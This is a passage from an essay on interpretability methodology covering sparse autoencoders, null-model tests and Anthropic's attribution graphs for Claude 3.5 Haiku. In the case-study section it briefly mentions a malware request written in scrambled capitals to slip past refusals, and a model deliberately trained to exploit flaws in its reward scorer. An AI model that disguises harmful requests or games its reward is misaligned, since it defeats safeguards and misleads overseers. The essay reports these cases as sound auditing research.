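The revised essay fits the last column best. The rest of the design can come from the Clarity team's experiments on curve detectors. Researchers could draw Vs of many widths, sizes and colors, rotate them, and plot the neuron's response. They could also repeat Cammarata's blind labeling of photographs, this time marking whether each contains a V. It would be better to have several people who have never heard of the dispute do the labeling.

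The same three precautions apply to language models. The researchers should fix the description before they see the test data. The new inputs should cover the neuron's whole range, with as many weak and moderate activations as strong ones. A description drawn from the top examples may fail on inputs that activate the neuron slightly less, as the Tübingen group found with photographs at the 99th percentile. The inputs should also include near misses. For example, Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for "tornado". If the neuron really detects words ending in "-ado", it should also respond to "avocado" and "desperado". If it doesn't, it has two meanings, and the words for them happen to share an ending.

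inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study to test the 90% figure.

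## Sparse autoencoders: a metric that misled and patterns that misled

Before Cammarata went back to single neurons, many researchers had concluded that neurons in language models responded to too many different things to be interpretable. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from a layer's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 most closely.

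People can interpret these features much as the Clarity team interpreted neurons, by looking at what makes each one fire. But unlike neurons, which are part of the model, these features come from a second training process, so their apparent meaning could come from the model, the text or the autoencoder itself.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder takes a vector x, which lists the activations of all the neurons in a layer, and computes how active each feature is:

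f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix with one row of weights for each feature, and b_d and b_e are constants that the autoencoder learns. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction among the neurons, with length 1, and f₁ is the activation of the first feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

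The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The sum of the activations is the L1 sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: French text with direction (1, 0), legal language with direction (0, 1), and DNA sequences with direction (0.6, 0.8). The neurons' activations are (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

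- French at 3 and legal language at 4, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). With λ = 1 the penalty is 7.
- DNA at 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is 5.

The loss favors DNA. An encoder can produce this answer by inhibiting the French feature. If its weights for that feature are 1 and −0.75, the feature gets 3 − 3 = 0 when the activations are (3, 4), but 3 when they are (3, 0).

If the text was actually a French contract, the autoencoder is wrong, and the loss doesn't reflect the mistake. People who use the method assume that real features are rare enough for the sparsest description to usually be the true one. Bricken and colleagues spent quite some time looking for a metric to test whether this assumption held, but found nothing satisfactory.

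### A better score and worse features

The L1 penalty also makes features activate more weakly than they should, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, the DNA feature should have an activation of 5, but the autoencoder minimizes (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5. Lowering the activation from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5. Researchers at Anthropic came to believe that shrinkage was one reason their autoencoders preserved less of a model's performance than they had hoped.

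The February installment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes an attempt to fix this. Jermyn and three colleagues replaced the penalty on each feature with (A/B) × tanh(B × f), where f is the feature's activation and A and B are adjustable constants. The tanh function rises in a nearly straight line near zero and then levels off at 1. If A and B are both 1, an activation of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 0.1, as under L1, but activations of 5 and 50 both get a penalty of about 1. Shrinking a strongly active feature therefore barely reduces its penalty.

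The team judged its autoencoders by two statistics. The first, L0, is the average number of features active at a time, and lower is better. The second is the share of the model's performance that it keeps when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. For example, if a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 90% of the loss. The tanh penalty gave better combinations of the two, often by a wide margin.

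Then the researchers looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that fire very often. The tanh autoencoders had many more of these, and the most frequent ones fired over 10% of the time, considerably more often than any under L1. A feature that fires this often is unlikely to represent anything specific.

L0 can't show this because it is an average. For example, two dictionaries might each have 10,000 features. In the first, every feature fires on 0.2% of words, so an average of 20 are active on each word. In the second, 100 features fire on 10% of words and the other 9,900 on 0.1%, which also gives an L0 of about 20, but half of that activity comes from the 100 frequent features, which probably mean nothing.

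Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, nor did several small changes to the autoencoder, and the team put the idea aside. The note gives no interpretability score, so the assessment of the features depends on the researchers' own reading.

A month later, in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn used the episode in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* as an example from their own team of the danger that Anscombe's quartet illustrates. They see the same mistake in some interpretability papers, which carefully measure a metric that nobody has shown to track the property of interest. They call this a kind of "Cargo-Cult Science", the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward form of science.

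Olah and Jermyn also explain why researchers keep relying on summary statistics. A researcher who presents results in a standard format seems, at worst, to be doing ordinary science. Familiar displays such as line plots also usually need a single number for each point, which encourages researchers to summarize. Richer data needs custom displays, which is why interpretability has depended so much on interactive visualization. Olah and Jermyn compare building these displays to the work of early chemists, many of whom blew their own glassware.

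Later in 2024, Anthropic tested two other ways of avoiding shrinkage, which, like the tanh penalty, produce more high-frequency features. One of them, TopK, keeps the K most active features and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder with K = 50 had 261 features that fired more than 1% of the time, compared with 13 in a standard one with an L0 of 38. Having been misled once, the researchers scored 100 features by hand without knowing which autoencoder each came from, and found no discernible difference in quality. Many of the most frequent features with K = 100 still looked uninterpretable, but with K = 20 the frequent ones seemed fine. Anthropic concluded that the tanh penalty might not have been as bad as it had thought, at least for large dictionaries with few features active at a time.

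By January 2025 Anthropic was using the tanh penalty again, in a training recipe that combined it with JumpReLU (*Circuits Updates*, 2025). JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that outputs zero until the input passes a threshold learned for each feature. Olah and Jermyn were right that the summary statistics had hidden a defect in those autoencoders. But the team could not tell from reading the features whether the defect came from the penalty or from the settings they had tried. A blind comparison across several settings, using both close reading and scores, did more to answer that question.

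### Patterns too striking to need statistics

If numbers can mislead in this way, qualitative work needs its own standard. Olah and Jermyn propose the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise or an artifact of measurement. The pattern must also come from the object of study, though nobody needs to understand it yet. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. It applies to patterns that nobody predicted, whereas researchers use a significance test to check data against a hypothesis they chose beforehand.

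Their first example is Hooke's drawing of cells. A flawed lens can distort an image, but it can't produce row after row of little chambers. Their two examples from neural networks are the elaborate images of DeepDream and the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They concede that people could argue over how to interpret those weights, but insist that "there's clearly something there". Such patterns can also appear in numbers. When researchers plot a network's performance against its size on logarithmic axes, the points fall on a surprisingly clean line, which suggests an underlying law.

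Olah and Jermyn think these examples hold up even if they were cherry-picked. Hooke might have looked at hundreds of dull things and left them out, but his picture of cells would still show something real. This is a bold reply to the usual complaint about qualitative work, and it is sound in Hooke's case. Olah and Jermyn expect such discoveries to be common in a young field, where nobody has yet made the obvious ones.

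The essay adds the condition that when several things interact, such as a network and an input, researchers have to consider each of them as a possible source of the pattern. Saliency maps, the heatmaps that changed little when researchers randomized a network's weights in 2018, can also look strikingly structured. But most of that structure comes from the photograph, so it isn't evidence about the network.

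### Readable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder's features come from just such an interaction, between a text and a network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, therefore asked what would happen if the network had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

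- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

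They measured interpretability automatically. For 100 random features from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read some of the texts on which the feature fires and wrote an explanation. It then received texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature fires on those tokens.

The trained and random models got similar scores, and both did far better than the control. This held across model sizes and layers, and was broadly true of standard measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct activations. The scores therefore could not be used to distinguish a trained model from a random one.

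The features help explain why. In a fully randomized Pythia, one feature in layer 20 fires on the token "Stark" in the town name Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions, and the name of the Marvel character Tony Stark. Another fires on "Christian", whether the text is about church leaders or Hans Christian Andersen. In the model before training, one fires on "trainers", both the people and the shoes. These features are easy to recognize, but they only track a string of letters.

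Such features don't require any learning. If a text gives the model a vector x that is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where z lists how active each direction is, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the short list z the same. A network with random weights can therefore pass on the identity of a token in a form that an autoencoder can find. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which Heap and colleagues studied in small experiments. They found signs that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input and may even add to it. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

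To see whether the trained models differed in kind from the random ones, the team measured how widely each feature spreads its activation over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature that fires only on "Stark" scores 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens scores 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

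The control had the highest entropy, yet its features made no sense, so high entropy is useful evidence only when combined with how well features fit their explanations. In random models, features that fired on many different tokens tended to get poor explanations. Only the trained models had features that did so and still fitted their explanations well. But the autoencoders also found simpler features in trained models. Among the sample features from the trained Pythia, one fires on "Security" and another mainly on "Development", and either could plausibly have come from a random model.

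Heap and colleagues first inferred that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised paper, they claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and they say the results do not support the broader conclusion. The narrower claim fits the results better because the entropy measurements show a difference that the average score hid.

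Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023, but it had far less effect on how people judged features. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a version of their one-layer model with random weights, then read the features. Many responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. Reading the features had revealed much the same difference that Heap and colleagues later needed to invent a new measure to find. In both of this section's episodes, a patient reader could see something that a summary statistic did not show.

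### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Reading helped less in a different experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized part of the autoencoder. They reasoned that if the directions an autoencoder learns are the model's true features, an autoencoder with random directions should do much worse.

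They first tested autoencoders on invented data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. As in the French contract problem, but on a large scale, an autoencoder can rebuild the data well from the wrong parts.

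On Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.90 for automated interpretability, and one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. On that test, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 and the constrained one 0.73. The researchers also inspected the highest-scoring features by hand, and some had abstract themes, such as deadlines and future events, or words for kindness.

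Directions that stayed "close" to their starting points could still learn a lot. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction at that limit could have a learned component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That is large in this model's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. With fixed random directions, the causal editing score dropped to around 0.6. With the encoder fixed instead, which determines when each feature fires, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

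All these autoencoders also take a trained model's activations as input, so a feature for kindness may well reflect something the model learned. But the experiment shows that a dictionary of readable features need not be the right one, and that a person can't tell whether it is by reading each feature's top examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that the top sentences for random directions in BERT had clear themes.

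### The dead salmon and the null model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analyzed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested thousands of small regions and deliberately not corrected for the number of tests, so some regions were bound to appear active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. A "dead salmon" is a case where researchers run their full analysis on a system known to lack what they are looking for and still get an explanation.

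The paper gives its own example, in which 300 sentences from film reviews were run through BERT with random weights and the activations were searched for correlations with whether a review was positive. The search found several significant correlations, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. The paper acknowledges that this is the easy case, because a standard correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but not with a random network.

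They divide the ways an interpretation can fail into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, for instance because researchers used too few examples or ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind they allow fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they show that information is present in a network and conclude that the network computes it.

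The tanh episode was a mismatch because L0 and recovered loss do not measure interpretability. Using the average scores of Pythia's features to infer what the model had learned was also a mismatch. Being able to rebuild (3, 4) from a dictionary in two ways is a small example of non-identifiability. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem because more data of the same kind does not solve it.

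For results that may be salmons, the authors propose a test against a null model. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B random versions of the network and count how many do at least as well as the real one. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random networks match the real one, p = 3/101, or about 0.03. If none does, p is about 0.01. Even 20 random networks are enough to get p just below 0.05 if none of them matches.

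In the paper's examples, this makes a large difference. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of a review much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from random versions of BERT. This can happen because a word like "terrible" has its own vector even in an untrained network, and a classifier can learn to recognize it. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones. In a test of whether a small Pythia represents where places are on a map, the trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference between trained and random was far too large to be chance. So the trained layers do add information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would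 suggest.

The choice of null matters as much as the arithmetic. Comparing against a network with random embeddings tests whether training had any effect, while comparing against one that keeps the trained embeddings tests whether training the later layers did. The paper also says its framework is not meant for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them. Olah and Jermyn could accept nearly all of the paper on those terms. The disagreement is over when exploration ends, because a striking feature found while exploring can easily appear in a paper as evidence of what a model has learned.

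### Connections that mean nothing

Anthropic researchers found a related problem in the weights (Olah, Turner and Conerly, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, 2025). Features in superposition have to share dimensions, so even if someone found every feature correctly, many of the weights between them would exist only because of this sharing.

Their simplest model takes a list of features x, compresses it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and expands it again:

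x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Ideally, every feature would come back unchanged, which would require a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to all others. Suppose the network stores five features in two dimensions, as directions 72 degrees apart. The weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, so each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbors and −0.81 to the other two. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the five totals are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 and a ReLU turn these into 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the network recovers the right feature, though somewhat weakened. But a person reading the weights would see the first feature strongly inhibiting two others, and might make up an explanation for it.

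The team trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and colored each weight by how much worse the network did without it. The plots resembled ones from *Towards Monosemanticity*, including one of how strongly a feature for Hebrew promotes each possible next token. The team then trained a second toy network from a different random start and compared the two. The useful weights were strongly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In 2023 Joshua Batson found the same pattern in two real language models and suspected that interference was the cause. The toy model shows that interference is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it did so in the real models. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

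A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provided better evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer and traced how it completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever the connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Other large weights had the function they appeared to have. For example, a feature for Chinese text promotes the pieces the model uses to build Chinese characters.

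Across the whole model, the researchers could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect and raise the loss by only about 0.01. But any safe pruning would still leave tens of millions of connections, too many to read. The model has 2.9 million parameters, and writing out every connection between its tokens, features and outputs produces about 331 million. Roughly half of these seemed to help at least slightly. Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which show what influenced the answer on one prompt, mainly because it was hard to separate useful weights from interference.

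### Finding the source of a pattern

None of this refutes the signal of structure as Olah and Jermyn define it. The "Stark" feature is real structure that comes from the text and how it is split into tokens. Olah and Jermyn had already warned, using saliency maps as an example, that researchers must rule out such sources. Anyone who took a readable feature as proof of what a model had learned, without checking an untrained model, was not applying their criterion.

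It is hard to rule out other sources of a pattern just by looking at it. Few people would have guessed how much readable structure a random network can pass on. Ruling out another source usually takes an experiment, such as a comparison with a null model. Hooke's equivalent would have been an empty slide. Other sources are easy to rule out for the curve detector weights, because the weights are a property of the network alone, with no photograph involved, and before training they were random numbers without any rotated curves. Features from an autoencoder have more possible sources, so they need more controls. Comparison with a random network tests how much comes from the text and the network's general design, and comparison with random directions tests what the autoencoder's training contributes.

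The claim about cherry-picking needs a similar limit. Suppose one meaningless feature in a thousand happens to look striking. In a dictionary of 4,096, about four would, and the chance of finding at least one is 98%. A single striking feature would then be almost no evidence that the dictionary had found anything meaningful. Hooke didn't have this problem, because no number of dull specimens would have produced a honeycomb of cells by accident. To check whether a striking feature is luck, researchers can compare the best examples from the trained network with the best from the null model. A feature for "Stark" fails this comparison. A feature in a trained Pythia that fires on the same idea across examples with no words in common would probably pass.

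Interference weights are a harder case because the pattern does come from the network. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle form a beautiful structure, which shows how the network packs its features together but not how it uses one feature to compute another. When Olah and colleagues trained some of their toy networks for longer, the interference became more orderly, so order is not a sign that a connection does useful work. The signal of structure can establish that there is something to explain, but confirming the explanation takes further evidence, such as the handwritten circuit for the curve detectors.

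Anthropic's 2024 blind test offers a way to combine the two approaches. Readers scored each feature separately for consistency and complexity. On the complexity scale, a single token such as an opening parenthesis gets 1 and a theme like "feelings of togetherness" gets 5. The "Stark" feature would score very high on consistency and very low on complexity, a difference that the automated scores for Pythia could not show. If readers scored a mixture of features from trained and untrained networks without knowing which were which, they would learn how much of what they find meaningful was there before training.

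## "On the Biology of a Large Language Model": case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary of readable features does not show how a language model combines them to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published on 27 March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model then five months old. They traced how it recalls facts, writes rhymes, adds numbers and refuses requests, studying one prompt at a time. They kept the biological comparisons of the earlier work and called qualitative investigations "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", so the paper is a good test of how far the naturalist stance can go.

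### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from the tokens of one prompt to one token of its answer. Haiku is a transformer, which alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and process each token's information separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total for each token, which later layers read.

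Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. They first train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features can take over the neurons' work. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. The predicted output of the third layer, for example, is

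ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and D₁₃ is the matrix that turns those activations into output at layer 3. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a tanh penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

The substitute is far from perfect. In a small 18-layer research model, replacing all the neurons with features left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore correct the substitute for each prompt by adding an error node wherever its output differs from that of the real neurons. The corrected model gives exactly the original answer, but nobody can interpret an error node or trace it back further.

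The next step is to freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation times the weight between them. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has three inputs:

- a Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, which contributes 2;
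- a feature for naming a capital with activation 3 and weight 0.6, which contributes 1.8;
- error nodes, which contribute 0.7.

The contributions add up to the feature's total input of 4.5, of which 0.7, or about 16%, is unexplained.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They rescale the inputs to each node so that their sizes add up to 1, then multiply along each path. In the example, Texas supplies 44% of the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature supplies half of the input to the final answer, Texas has an influence of 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 through this path. The researchers add up these products over all paths and keep the most influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and a looser one kept 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the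 graph accounts for, was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.87 with 236.

Finally, someone reads the remaining features, labels them and groups those that play a similar role. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent their own groups are and leave readers to judge. Later, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed a way to cluster features with less human labor, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) described an automatic pipeline that labeled graphs for 100 questions about capitals.

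### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could do this by first identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph. Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to "Austin".

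The graph describes the substitute, so the team tested it on Haiku itself, having chosen the labels and groups beforehand. They pushed each group of features to a negative multiple of its usual activation:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and Haiku named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but hardly affected the Texas ones.
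- Suppressing the capital-naming features made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers then analyzed the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is much better evidence than the suppression, which can change an answer just by damaging the computation. Damage alone would not produce the capital of California. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. Swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, and one well outside the normal range may work through connections the model doesn't normally use. The experiments also don't show how much of Haiku's ordinary answer comes from the two-step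 route and how much from the shortcut.

Arora and colleagues repeated the case on 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, tracing neurons instead of learned features. They found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, and adjusting those neurons changed the answer. The two-step route is therefore not specific to Haiku, to one prompt or to Anthropic's transcoder.

### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

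In the second case, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, before the second line had begun. There, features for the rhyme with "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". Because Haiku writes one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

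The team calls this planning because the features for a later word influence the words that lead up to it. Several interventions support this:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit".
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green", at one token after another. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline.
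- In the graph for "like", a word in the middle of the line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit".
- In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

The second result is the most informative, because if the "green" feature only made Haiku more likely to write "green", activating it closer to the end of the line should have worked at least as well. The 25 poems show how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it makes its own. The team found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right feature.

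Evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires for words rhyming with "night" and on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not specifically to the newline. For *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. The newline's advantage over the first position in the next line grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest.

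A classifier can find information that the model never uses. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that Hanna and Ameisen apply a stricter standard in their later work on rhymes. The model must represent the word before writing it, and that representation must affect whether the model writes it. The "rabbit" experiments meet both conditions.

### Addition, where the team could check its labels

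Researchers can rarely check a feature's label against every relevant input, but they can for two-digit addition, which has only 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the sum and another to find its last digit, then combines the results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

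One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The team noticed that it also fires in astronomical tables and academic citations, where no sum is written out. In one citation, it fires just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a good example of close reading, since someone had to wonder why an arithmetic feature would fire on a citation, and the explanation correctly predicted the new last digit.

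The same case shows how unreliable labels can be. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labeled addition features from ordinary text alone. For example, they thought a feature for 6 + 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They caught these errors by plotting each feature over all 10,000 problems. They expect labeling to be much harder with dozens of slightly different refusal features, which can't be plotted this way. They also report that suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 + 59 led Haiku to answer 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing those for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

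### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They add that even these cases cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model, and that their diagrams are subjective simplifications of much larger graphs. They therefore present the cases as existence proofs, each meant to show that a mechanism operates in a particular context, though it may not operate elsewhere.

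The two papers are also specific about what the graphs leave out:

- **Attention.** The graphs take the attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on option B, but it doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct.
- **Errors.** When someone asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The team could not find out what had triggered the refusal.
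- **Silent features.** Sometimes an answer depends on a feature not firing. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which familiar names suppress, but a graph shows only active features unless someone adds the others by hand.
- **Features that are too narrow.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No single feature fired on all twelve, so "say 'during'" is a label for a group that a person has put together.

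Some of the interventions are weaker tests than they seem. When the team changes a feature, they hold the activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer must agree with the graph. They acknowledge that this agreement is trivial and give the most weight to changes in what Haiku writes. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In broader tests, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse many layers later.

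The charge of cherry-picking does little damage to the existence proofs, because choosing a prompt for its readable graph cannot make California features produce "Sacramento". It would matter more if the team had chosen cases because the interventions worked. They write that they tried to run these tests only after settling on a case, so a count of the cases that went on to fail would be valuable. Some results include controls that selection affects less. In a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, a feature for those flaws fired on all 100 short prompts when they were laid out as a conversation, but on only one without that layout.

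The charge is stronger against the paper's general statements. The paper says that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, and that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". A set of readable cases cannot establish these claims about frequency. Prompts on which the model relies mainly on attention tend to produce unhelpful graphs, so the missing three quarters of prompts may differ in kind from the published cases. The paper is more careful about safety, warning that if its methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

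### Many explanations for one small network

Competing explanations of a network can all pass every intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could check very large numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways.

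They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then worked out which logical step each neuron could be performing. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching them to neurons.

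Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. A network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

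Méloux and colleagues did not study transformers or attribution graphs. They accept that the problem may not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who claims this should show why. Attribution graphs avoid one form of the problem, because a given transcoder and pruning rule produce a single graph for each prompt. But different transcoders can produce different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a long chain of Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. With a cross-layer transcoder, the chain collapsed into features at the first layer, and the graph no longer showed the reinforcement. If the reinforcement happens in the model, the simpler graph is an inaccurate account of how the model reaches its answer.

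Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a model. Wu and colleagues defended their method this way in 2024, after Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can work through normally dormant pathways. The reply is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's answer, but it helps an auditor less, because an auditor needs to know how the model actually reached its answer.

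### Two analysts, one model

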